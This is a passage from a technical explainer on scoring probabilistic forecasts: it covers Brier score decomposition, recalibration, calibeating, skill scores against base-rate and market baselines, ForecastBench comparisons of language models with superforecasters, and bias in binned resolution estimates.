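The first part is the calibration loss. It is zero when every forecast equals the frequency of "yes" among the questions that received it, and a forecaster who achieves this is called calibrated. The second part is the refinement loss. It depends only on which questions received the same forecast, not on the value of that forecast, and it is zero when all questions with the same forecast have the same answer.

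The refinement loss splits further. Let *b* be the base rate, which is also the average of *c* over all the questions. The variance of *c* is E[*c*²] − *b*², so

E[*c*(1 − *c*)] = *b* − E[*c*²]

= *b*(1 − *b*) − Var(*c*).

*b*(1 − *b*) is the uncertainty of the questions, which no forecaster can influence. The variance of *c* is the resolution, which measures how much the frequency of "yes" differs between the forecaster's groups. The Brier score is therefore calibration loss minus resolution plus uncertainty. The table applies this formula to the running example and to three forecasters from the discussion of updating and coherence: the half-step forecaster (0.55 and 0.25), the coin-swayed one (0.7 or 0.1 at random) and a backwards one that gives 0.1 to the likely half and 0.7 to the unlikely half.

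| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration loss | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Base-rate | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Informed | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Half-step | 0.1725 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Coin-swayed | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Backwards | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The overconfident forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 where the frequency of "yes" is 0.7 and 0.02 where it is 0.1, so its calibration loss is (0.25² + 0.08²)/2, or 0.034. It has the same resolution as the informed forecaster because it sorts the questions the same way. The coin-swayed forecaster uses the same two probabilities as the informed one, but 40% of the questions in each of its groups turn out "yes", so its resolution is zero.

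The two empty forecasters also have zero resolution, and they differ only in calibration loss. A forecaster that always answers *x* scores *b*(1 − *b*) + (*x* − *b*)², so it does best by answering the base rate, *b*. Yates (1982) points out in *External Correspondence* that even this takes some knowledge. Most people don't know how often borrowers default on personal loans, and a banker's constant forecast would be much closer to the base rate than theirs.

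Subtracting the uncertainty matters when forecasters answer different questions. In an example from Yates, one diagnostician has a Brier score of 0.13 and another has 0.23, but 10% of the first one's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the second one's. The uncertainty is therefore 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second. The first diagnostician does 0.04 worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, and the second does 0.0175 better.

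Yates also found in an experiment that people tended to answer 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event, although how much they said they knew had little to do with how well they forecast. The calibration loss understates how much this habit worsens a score. If the informed forecaster answered 0.5 on a random selection of questions, its score on them would worsen by 0.10 on average, of which 0.01 is calibration loss and 0.09 is lost resolution.

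### Different names for the same parts

These quantities have several names, and some names mean different things in different papers. Sanders, whom Yates describes as apparently the first to split the score, used "resolution" in 1963 for what is now usually called refinement loss, so a lower value was better. In 1973 Murphy used it for the variance of *c*, so a higher value was better. The informed forecaster has a resolution of 0.15 in Sanders's sense and 0.09 in Murphy's.

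*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) treats scores as rewards, so both components of a score increase as forecasts improve. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) keeps Murphy's terms and extends them to questions with more than two possible answers. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning paper, uses "error" for the losses and "sharpness" for resolution.

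| Source | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | reliability | resolution | no separate term |
| Murphy | reliability | no separate term | resolution |
| DeGroot and Fienberg | calibration, as a reward | refinement, as a reward | no separate term |
| Bröcker | reliability | average entropy | resolution, also sharpness |
| Berta and colleagues | calibration error | refinement error | sharpness |

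"Reliability" is a misleading name for a loss, because high reliability then means that the forecasts are poorly calibrated. "Sharpness" is ambiguous, because other researchers use it for the spread of the forecasts, which one can measure without knowing the outcomes. The coin-swayed forecaster is as sharp as the informed one in that sense, but has no resolution.

### What recalibration can repair

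An evaluator who has seen enough outcomes can replace each forecast *p* with *c*, the frequency of the event when the forecast was *p*. This recalibration removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss unchanged. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that it works for every proper scoring rule. Someone who knows only a forecaster's answers and past record can therefore outscore that forecaster, unless it is already calibrated. Berta and colleagues prove a converse, that the refinement loss is the lowest loss any relabelling of the forecasts can reach.

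A forecaster can have zero refinement loss even if the labels are absurd. Yates imagines an analyst who forecasts whether the Dow Jones average will rise, giving one of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on before every rise and one of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on before every fall. This analyst has a refinement loss of zero, and anyone who works out the code can predict the market perfectly. By contrast, relabelling the constant-half forecaster's answers only produces the base-rate forecaster. In their guide to forecast verification, Zhu and Ebert draw the same distinction for weather forecasts, where statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

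Recalibrating the backwards forecaster means changing its 0.1 to 0.7 and its 0.7 to 0.1. Many standard methods cannot do this because they preserve the order of the forecasts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, explain that users often rely on the ranking, which an order-preserving correction leaves intact except for ties. The best such correction for the backwards forecaster gives 0.4 to both halves, which removes all the information in its forecasts. High resolution therefore shows that forecasts carry information, but the higher forecasts may still go with the less likely events. Yates's own version of the split shows the direction through the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which is 0.09 for the informed forecaster and −0.09 for the backwards one.

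Combining forecasts can also create calibration loss. The average of the informed and base-rate forecasters' answers is 0.55 on one half of the questions and 0.25 on the other, the same as the half-step forecaster's answers. Both forecasters are calibrated, but their average has a calibration loss of 0.0225. DeGroot and Fienberg also consider choosing at random which of two calibrated forecasters to follow on each question. The result is still calibrated, but it can't be more refined than both.

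Berta and colleagues tracked calibration loss and refinement loss while training a neural network to classify small images, and found that the two reached their minimums at different times. Stopping when the total loss is lowest therefore minimizes neither. When they instead stopped at the lowest refinement loss and recalibrated afterwards, the final loss was smaller across several kinds of model and data.

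### Other proper scores

The same split works for every proper scoring rule. Let *s*(*p*, *q*) be the expected penalty for forecasting *p* when the true probability is *q*. The entropy of the score is *e*(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *q*), the expected penalty for forecasting the true probability. The divergence is *d*(*p*, *q*) = *s*(*p*, *q*) − *s*(*q*, *q*), the extra expected penalty for forecasting *p* instead. A score is proper exactly when its divergence is never negative. For the Brier score, the entropy is *q*(1 − *q*) and the divergence is (*p* − *q*)².

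Within a group that received the forecast *p*, the average penalty is *s*(*p*, *c*), which equals *d*(*p*, *c*) + *e*(*c*) by definition. Averaging over the groups gives

E[score] = E[*d*(*p*, *c*)] + E[*e*(*c*)].

These are the calibration loss and the refinement loss. To split the refinement loss, Bröcker considers a forecaster that always answers the base rate *b*. Its penalty *s*(*b*, *c*) is linear in *c*, and *c* averages to *b* over the groups, so its average penalty is *s*(*b*, *b*), or *e*(*b*). The refinement loss E[*e*(*c*)] is therefore *e*(*b*) − E[*d*(*b*, *c*)], which is uncertainty minus resolution.

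The most common alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.105 and a forecast of 0.1 receives a penalty of 2.303. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the parts of this score are standard quantities in information theory. The refinement loss is the conditional entropy of the outcome given the forecast, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who has seen the forecast. The resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which measures how much the forecast reduces that uncertainty.

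| Forecaster | Log score | Calibration loss | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-half | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Base-rate | 0.673 | 0 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Informed | 0.468 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.673 |
| Overconfident | 0.672 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.673 |

The informed forecaster's resolution of 0.205 is about 0.30 bits, where one bit is the information in a full answer to an evenly balanced question. The overconfident forecaster has the same resolution, but its calibration loss cancels almost all of it, so it barely beats the base rate. This is because it gives 0.95 to 150 questions that turn out "no", and each of these adds a penalty of 3.0. If it said 0.96 instead of 0.95, its score would be 0.702, worse than the constant-half forecaster's.

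The log score alone would thus rank this forecaster below one that knows nothing, although recalibrating it would recover the informed forecaster. Bröcker doesn't prove a general ranking for forecasters with calibration loss, since one forecaster's poor calibration may outweigh another's lack of resolution. An evaluator who reports only the total can't tell whether a poor score comes from poor calibration or lack of resolution.

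### When one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another

DeGroot and Fienberg define an order among calibrated forecasters that does not depend on any particular score. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could imitate B's, using random draws if necessary, and the result would be calibrated. The informed forecaster is more refined than the base-rate forecaster because anyone can replace 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.4. The reverse fails because tossing a coin to replace each 0.4 with 0.7 or 0.1 produces the coin-swayed forecaster, which is not calibrated.

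DeGroot and Fienberg give several equivalent conditions for a calibrated forecaster A to be at least as refined as another, B. One is that their forecasts can be paired so that each of B's forecasts equals the average of the forecasts from A that are paired with it. Another is that the average of every convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least as high over A's forecasts as over B's. Because the negative of a proper score's entropy is always convex, the second condition explains why a more refined calibrated forecaster, like the better-informed ones that Holzmann and Eulert studied, never has a worse expected score under a proper scoring rule. The base-rate forecaster is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters, and one that always gives 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined.

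This order leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked. For example, a ruling-out forecaster might answer 0 on 360 of the 1,000 questions, all of which turn out "no", and 0.625 on the other 640, of which 400 turn out "yes". It is calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.64 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.15, the same as the informed forecaster's. Other proper scores differ between the two. One is the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) and negates the result so that lower is better.

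| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (0.7 and 0.1) | 0.150 | 0.468 | −0.834 |
| Ruling-out (0.625 and 0) | 0.150 | 0.423 | −0.826 |

The log score favours the ruling-out forecaster because it rewards certainty that proves correct, while the spherical score favours the informed one. Users' preferences would differ too. Someone who should act only if the probability exceeds 0.65 can act on the informed forecaster's 0.7 but not on the ruling-out forecaster's 0.625. Someone who takes a minor precaution whenever the probability exceeds 0.05 can skip it 360 times with the ruling-out forecaster and never with the informed one.

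*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) argues that refinement has nothing to do with how good a forecaster is. Two forecasters with the same evidence should give the same calibrated probability, according to the paper, so their refinement can differ only if their evidence does. This assumes that a forecaster gives different answers to different evidence. An uninformative forecaster breaks that assumption, because it may have read everything the informed forecaster has read and still answer 0.4 each time. An evaluator of language models can give every model the same articles, so a difference in refinement can be due to what the models did with them.

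### What is lost by grouping unlike questions

Refinement loss combines what nobody could have known with what the forecaster failed to use. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls the gap between the available information and the information used the grouping loss, and warns that people who calibrate classifiers can easily overlook it. Suppose *q* is the true probability given all the evidence available to the forecaster. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, for the Brier score,

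E[(*p* − *y*)²] = E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[(*c* − *q*)²] + E[*q*(1 − *q*)].

The middle term is the grouping loss, which arises when the forecaster gives the same probability to questions that the evidence would have separated. Their example has two equally common types of case, in which the event happens with probability 0.9 and 0.1. A forecaster that always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a grouping loss of 0.16. The other 0.09 of its 0.25 Brier score is unavoidable for anyone who knows only the type of case. In the running example, if the evidence only separates the two halves, the grouping loss is the 0.09 by which the base-rate forecaster's score is worse than the informed forecaster's.

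Even the informed forecaster may have missed something. Suppose the likely half contained 300 questions on which "yes" had probability 0.9 and 200 on which it had probability 0.4, and the forecaster could have told them apart by reading more closely. The average is still 0.7, so a plot of frequencies against forecasts would look perfect. But the forecaster's grouping loss would be 0.06 on that half, or 0.03 overall, and only 0.12 of its score of 0.15 would be unavoidable.

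The unavoidable part depends on what counts as available evidence. With better sources, some of it could count as grouping loss, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a fourth term for such hidden differences between cases. They conclude that recalibration reduces only the calibration loss, that reducing the grouping loss requires forecasts that keep more of the evidence, and that reducing the rest requires better evidence. The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes *q*, so an evaluator has to use a strong reference model in its place.

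### Calibration without knowledge

A calibrated or coherent forecaster may know very little. The base-rate forecaster is calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg call someone who gives the same forecast every day "clearly useless" to anyone who knows the base rate. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) compare two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, and the other always says 50%. Both are calibrated over any even number of days, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

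The choice of questions can also make a forecaster look calibrated. On the 1,000 questions, the constant-half forecaster has a calibration loss of 0.01. Suppose the evaluator adds the negation of every question, as a consistency test might. Exactly half of the 2,000 answers are then "yes", so the calibration loss falls to zero, even though the forecaster still has no resolution.

Calibration does not require knowing even the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next day can guarantee a calibration loss that shrinks towards zero, whatever the weather does.

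No fixed rule can achieve this. If it rained whenever the rule forecast below 0.5 and stayed dry otherwise, every forecast would be at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain in its group, and the calibration loss would be at least 0.25. The forecaster therefore has to choose its forecasts partly at random, and the guarantee assumes that the weather does not depend on that day's random draw.

Foster and Hart describe some procedures of this kind as extremely simple. In one, the forecaster chooses among the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each number, it records the gap, which is the frequency of rain on the days it gave that forecast minus the forecast. If a number has no gap or has not been used yet, the forecaster uses it. If every number has a gap, the gap at 0 must be positive and the gap at 1 must be negative, so some number with a positive gap must be directly below one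 with a negative gap. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the expected gap zero.

Suppose it has rained on 46% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 48% of the days with a forecast of 0.5. The gaps between frequency and forecast are +0.06 and −0.02. Using only these gaps and no information about the day's weather, the forecaster says 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. Rain would tend to widen the gap at 0.4 and narrow the one at 0.5, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. In the long run, the expected calibration loss is at most a quarter of the squared distance between neighbouring forecast values, which is 0.0025 here.

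This method needs a steady supply of outcomes. A language model answering 1,000 questions at once, or questions about 2028, could not use it. But a forecasting service that answers similar questions every week could become calibrated this way without learning anything about the events.

### Gaining calibration without losing refinement

A knowledgeable forecaster who switched to such a procedure would gain calibration but discard its expertise. Foster and Hart ask whether it can become calibrated without this loss. Recalibrating with hindsight removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss unchanged, but it requires frequencies that are known only at the end. "Calibeating" is Foster and Hart's term for matching this result as the outcomes arrive, with a Brier score no higher than the original forecaster's refinement loss, apart from an error that vanishes over time.

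Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of "yes" on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that number. For example, if it rained on 40% of the previous days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. This works for any sequence of outcomes and any forecasts, even if the frequencies never converge.

Not knowing the final frequencies in advance adds little to the score. When a forecaster uses a number for the *n*th time, replacing it with the running frequency adds at most 1/*n* to the total squared error, compared with replacing it with the final frequency. Over 500 uses, the total added is at most 1 + ln 500, or about 7.2. The overconfident forecaster uses two numbers 500 times each, so the corrected forecasts would have a Brier score of at most 0.15 + 14.4/1,000, or about 0.164, whatever the order of the questions. If the order were random,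 the expected score would be about 0.152. Both are better than the original 0.184. The same correction makes the constant-half forecaster give the base rate so far, which brings its score close to 0.24 but gives it no resolution.

The corrected forecasts may still have some calibration loss, so Foster and Hart give a second procedure that uses randomness and is also guaranteed to be calibrated. They extend the results to several forecasters, constructing a single procedure that does at least as well as the refinement loss of each.

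These results concerned the Brier score, apart from a variant for the log score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, May 2026) examines whether they hold for all bounded proper scores at once, which excludes the log score because its penalties have no upper limit. The calibration results do hold for all of them. The divergence of a bounded proper score is at most a constant times the distance between *p* and *c*, so when the Brier calibration loss shrinks towards zero, the calibration loss under every such score does too.

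Calibeating doesn't carry over in this way. The ruling-out forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15, equal to the informed forecaster's refinement loss, so it calibeats the informed forecaster under that score. It doesn't under the spherical score, where its −0.826 is worse than the informed forecaster's −0.834. Foster and Hart use the spherical score in their own counterexample, in which both forecasters are also perfectly calibrated.

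Their remedy is to group the questions by both forecasts together. Suppose 110 of the ruling-out forecaster's zeros fall in the likely half and 250 in the unlikely half. Then 350 of the remaining 390 questions in the likely half turn out "yes", or about 90%, as do 50 of the remaining 250 in the unlikely half, or 20%. Forecasting these frequencies would give a Brier score of about 0.076, half that of either original forecaster. The new forecaster would also be more refined than both, so it would do at least as well under every proper score. Foster and Hart call this complete calibeating and prove that a forecaster can achieve it as the outcomes arrive. They also show that the simple method, which uses the running frequency for each forecast, works for all proper scores whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but not for all bounded proper scores.

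The extension to other scores matters because every decision based on a forecast defines its own proper score. Suppose a user can take bets that gain 20 cents if the answer is "yes" and lose 80 cents if it is "no", so that a bet is worthwhile only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. If she trusted the overconfident forecaster's 0.95, she would take all 500 bets on the likely half, winning $70 on some and losing $120 on the rest. If the forecaster had said 0.7, she would have declined them and lost nothing. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration loss under the score defined by such a decision equals the user's regret, meaning how much better she could have done by responding to the true frequencies. This regret is zero for any calibrated forecaster, including the base-rate forecaster, but whether relying on the base-rate forecaster's 0.4 costs her money depends on how many good bets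 she could have found using the evidence.

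## Setting a requirement for sharpness and resolution

Calibration protects users from regret, but an evaluator who requires only calibration will accept the base-rate forecaster, which is calibrated but uninformative. To exclude it, the evaluator needs a second requirement, which statisticians usually state in terms of sharpness, a property of the forecasts alone.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

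Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. This means that among forecasters whose probabilities agree with the outcomes, an evaluator should prefer the one whose forecasts are most concentrated. They consider quantities such as temperature and wind speed, so a forecast is a probability distribution and a sharp forecast is a narrow one.

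They illustrate the principle with a simulation that draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and repeats this 10,000 times. μ stands for everything a meteorologist could observe about today's weather. The ideal forecaster sees μ and quotes the distribution the outcome is drawn from. The climatological forecaster, the equivalent of the base-rate forecaster when the outcome is a quantity, ignores μ and always quotes the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

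The usual calibration check computes the share of each forecast distribution that lies below the outcome. If the forecasts are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters pass this check, and their prediction intervals also contain about as many outcomes as they should.

| | Ideal | Climatological |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval | 90.0% | 90.7% |
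| Width of the 50% interval | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| Width of the 90% interval | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Log score | 1.41 | 1.75 |

The climatological forecaster's intervals are √2 times as wide as the ideal forecaster's because it ignores μ. The log score combines calibration and sharpness, so the ideal forecaster also has the better (lower) log score.

The simulation includes a forecaster that sees μ but distorts it in one of three ways, chosen at random each round. Its errors nearly cancel over the 10,000 rounds, so it passes the check on shares too, although none of its forecasts is right. Its intervals are wider than the ideal forecaster's and narrower than the climatological one's, and its log score also falls between theirs.

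Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that the forecasts of any sufficiently calibrated forecaster are at least as spread out as those of the ideal forecaster. They prove this for forecasters that always give the same distribution. They also construct forecasters that meet a weaker calibration requirement but are sharper than the ideal forecaster, so they claim more certainty than anyone could justify. The principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration therefore works only if the calibration requirement is strict enough.

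### When spread equals resolution

For yes-or-no questions, the connection between sharpness and resolution takes one line to prove. Resolution is the variance of *c*, the frequency of "yes" among questions that received the same forecast *p*. A calibrated forecaster has *p* = *c* in every group, so

Var(*p*) = Var(*c*) = resolution.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster has zero calibration loss, so its Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*) − Var(*p*), where *b* is the base rate and Var(*p*) is the variance of its forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters answering the same questions, the one whose forecasts vary most has the best Brier score. The informed forecaster's forecasts have a variance of 0.09, equal to its resolution, and the base-rate forecaster's have zero variance.

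The equality fails without calibration, and it can fail in either direction.

| Forecaster | Answers | Variance of the answers | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 and 0.02 | 0.216 | 0.09 |
| Half-step | 0.55 and 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Coin-swayed | 0.7 or 0.1 at random | 0.09 | 0 |

An evaluator who measured resolution by the spread of the answers would overestimate the overconfident forecaster's information by more than a factor of two and underestimate the half-step forecaster's by a factor of four. Requiring a minimum spread is therefore safe only after the evaluator has checked calibration against outcomes.

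### The skill score

An evaluator who has outcomes can also compare a forecaster directly with an empty one. The skill score is

1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(baseline's Brier score).

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that does no better than the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. If the baseline is always forecasting the base rate *b*, which scores *b*(1 − *b*), the skill score equals resolution minus calibration loss, divided by uncertainty. For the informed forecaster this is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375.

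| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Skill against constant-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Half-step | 0.1725 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Overconfident | 0.184 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Base-rate | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Constant-half | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Coin-swayed | 0.33 | −0.375 | −0.32 |

The two columns differ little because a base rate of 0.4 is close to 0.5. With rarer events, an uninformative forecaster can look skilled against the constant-half baseline. If only 10% of the questions turn out "yes", a forecaster that always answers 0.1 gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill of 0.64 against constant-half. On its own, a Brier score far below 0.25 may only reflect how rare the events were.

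A pooled score has a similar problem when a question set mixes common and rare events. Paleka and colleagues, in their paper on the pitfalls of evaluating language models, imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores 0.125. A forecaster that knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1 overall, which looks better. Computing skill within each group and averaging the two reverses the order, giving 0.5 for the first forecaster and 0.2 for the second. Neither average is the correct one, so reporting skill separately for each group is more informative.

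The same paper has an example in which strict insistence on calibration favours an uninformative forecaster. Of 100 cardinals, one will become pope. A base-rate forecaster gives each of them 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, who include the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners is elected, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, so this forecaster has some calibration loss. But its Brier score is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the base-rate forecaster, which is a skill of 0.14. A single conclave is too small a sample to tell whether 10% was wrong. An evaluator who rejects forecasters for measured miscalibration before looking at anything else could reject this forecaster and keep the base-rate one, which uses no information about the individual candidates.

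### Which baseline to use

A skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on a baseline, so the choice of baseline determines what counts as knowledge. The overall frequency of "yes" is the weakest reasonable baseline. The evaluator should estimate this frequency from earlier questions where possible, since nobody could have known in advance the frequency among the questions being scored.

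A stronger baseline is the frequency in a reference class, a group of similar questions. In the running example, suppose the likely half of the bills have support from both parties and the unlikely half from only one. Anyone with records of past bills could then forecast 0.7 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The informed forecaster's skill is 0.375 against the overall frequency but zero against this baseline. The second figure is the relevant one if the evaluator wants to know whether a forecaster reads the news.

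The choice of baseline would have mattered on Andrews and Sarkar's panel of stock returns. Their best model has a skill of 0.21 against a constant forecast of 0.5. If returns were normal, its skill against the fixed table of normal probabilities would be only about 0.04, and the worst model's would be negative.

The evaluator also has to choose the reference classes, and could group a question about a Senate bill with all bills, all Senate bills, or all Senate bills in election years. Narrow classes are more relevant but contain fewer past cases, so their frequencies are less reliable. Fixing the classes before any outcomes are known prevents the evaluator from picking the ones that make a favourite model look good.

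Using the crowd forecast or a prediction market's price as the baseline avoids this choice, because many people have already weighed the available evidence. These are usually the hardest baselines to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents search the news and a supervising agent settles their disagreements. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.1258 and the market price had 0.1106. The system's skill is therefore about 0.50 against constant-half and −0.14 against the market.

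A forecaster with negative skill against the market can still provide information that the market lacks. Alur and colleagues fitted the weighted average of the market's and the system's forecasts that best predicted the outcomes. The weights were 0.67 for the market and 0.33 for the system, and on questions left out of the fitting the average scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained information that the price did not reflect, at least on these questions. An evaluator can run this regression as well as comparing scores to test whether a model adds to what people already know.

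Baselines of this kind are available only where people have forecast the same questions. Paleka and colleagues argue that a model with access to the crowd's forecast can match the crowd by copying, without any forecasting ability, and they propose measuring the model's edge over the crowd. The evaluator can then show the model the crowd's forecast, since copying it gives the model no edge.

### What ForecastBench measures

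ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses several of these baselines. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and half come from templates applied to databases on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and economic statistics. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after adjusting for question difficulty. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes a score of 100% as perfect, 50% as an uninformed guess and 0% as maximally wrong.

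The best-known reference point on the leaderboard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters still led on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system.

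The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on market questions. Tests of equal accuracy gave *p*-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. High *p*-values mean only that the data do not rule out equal accuracy. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

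The human baseline is also old. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it needs a statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions. Respondents quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* object to this. One adds that if developers keep submitting systems, some will eventually beat the baseline by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the institute also lists the baseline's age among its caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

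Parity with superforecasters does not show that either the system or the superforecasters forecast better than the market. The market questions come with a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that a forecaster who submitted that price would have a Brier Index of 70.93. On 11 August 2026, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the copied price.

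Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts individually. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017) beat the market. Others had singled out those two before the analysis, so Dominus considers the uncorrected figures fair for them. These tests compare the forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt. Entries with search tools could have looked up the newer price, but for the others this is a somewhat harsher test than a comparison with the price they were given.

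ForecastBench's baseline models score much better when they are given the market price. The benchmark runs them with and without it on identical questions. According to Dominus, their median index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they would have done better by repeating it. Alur and colleagues had found the same of the best earlier system on prediction-market questions. That system had seen the price and scored 0.109, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better).

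*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* uses a baseline of this type, which takes the crowd's forecast for each of the benchmark's market questions and an estimate from past data for each dataset question. On 400 settled questions, only the paper's new system was significantly better than this baseline overall, although the comparison included leading agents with web search. Past frequencies and other people's forecasts thus account for most of what these systems achieve on the benchmark, which their Brier scores alone would not show.

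### How a small sample invents resolution

A forecaster that fails to beat the baseline may still have useful information. To find out, the evaluator has to estimate its resolution, but small samples make every forecaster's resolution look higher than it is.

Language models rarely repeat a number exactly. Suppose a model knows only that the base rate is 0.4, but its answers wander between 0.35 and 0.45 for no reason connected with the questions. An evaluator sorts 200 settled questions by forecast into ten bins of 20 and computes the frequency of "yes" in each. The true frequency is *b* = 0.4 everywhere, so the resolution is zero. But the observed frequency in a bin of 20 varies by chance, with a variance of *b*(1 − *b*)/20. The overall frequency moves with the bins, which removes a variance of *b*(1 − *b*)/200 from the gap between them. For *K* equal bins and *N* questions, the expected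 resolution is therefore

*b*(1 − *b*) × (*K*/*N* − 1/*N*) = *b*(1 − *b*) × (*K* − 1)/*N*.

With ten bins and 200 questions, this is 0.24 × 9/200, or about 0.011, so the empty forecaster seems to have about an eighth of the informed forecaster's resolution. The same chance variation adds about 0.012 to its measured calibration loss. The two errors almost cancel, so they distort the split between calibration and resolution but do not bias the Brier score itself.

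Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real differences. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, show this with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. They call the choice of ten bins somewhat arbitrary but find that two bins lose too much information. With ten bins, only 15 forecasts fell between 40% and 49%, and it rained after 8 of them (53%). The standard error for so few forecasts is about 13 percentage points, so these forecasts may have been perfectly calibrated.

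### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected noise. For a bin with *n* questions and an observed frequency *f*, an unbiased estimate of the noise variance is *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1). The evaluator subtracts this from the squared gap between the bin's frequency and the overall frequency, averages over the questions, and adds back the same estimate computed for the overall frequency. If 9 of a bin's 20 questions resolved "yes", against 40% overall, the squared gap is 0.0025 but the estimated noise is 0.013, so the bin contributes a negative amount. An empty forecaster's total is zero on average and often slightly negative.

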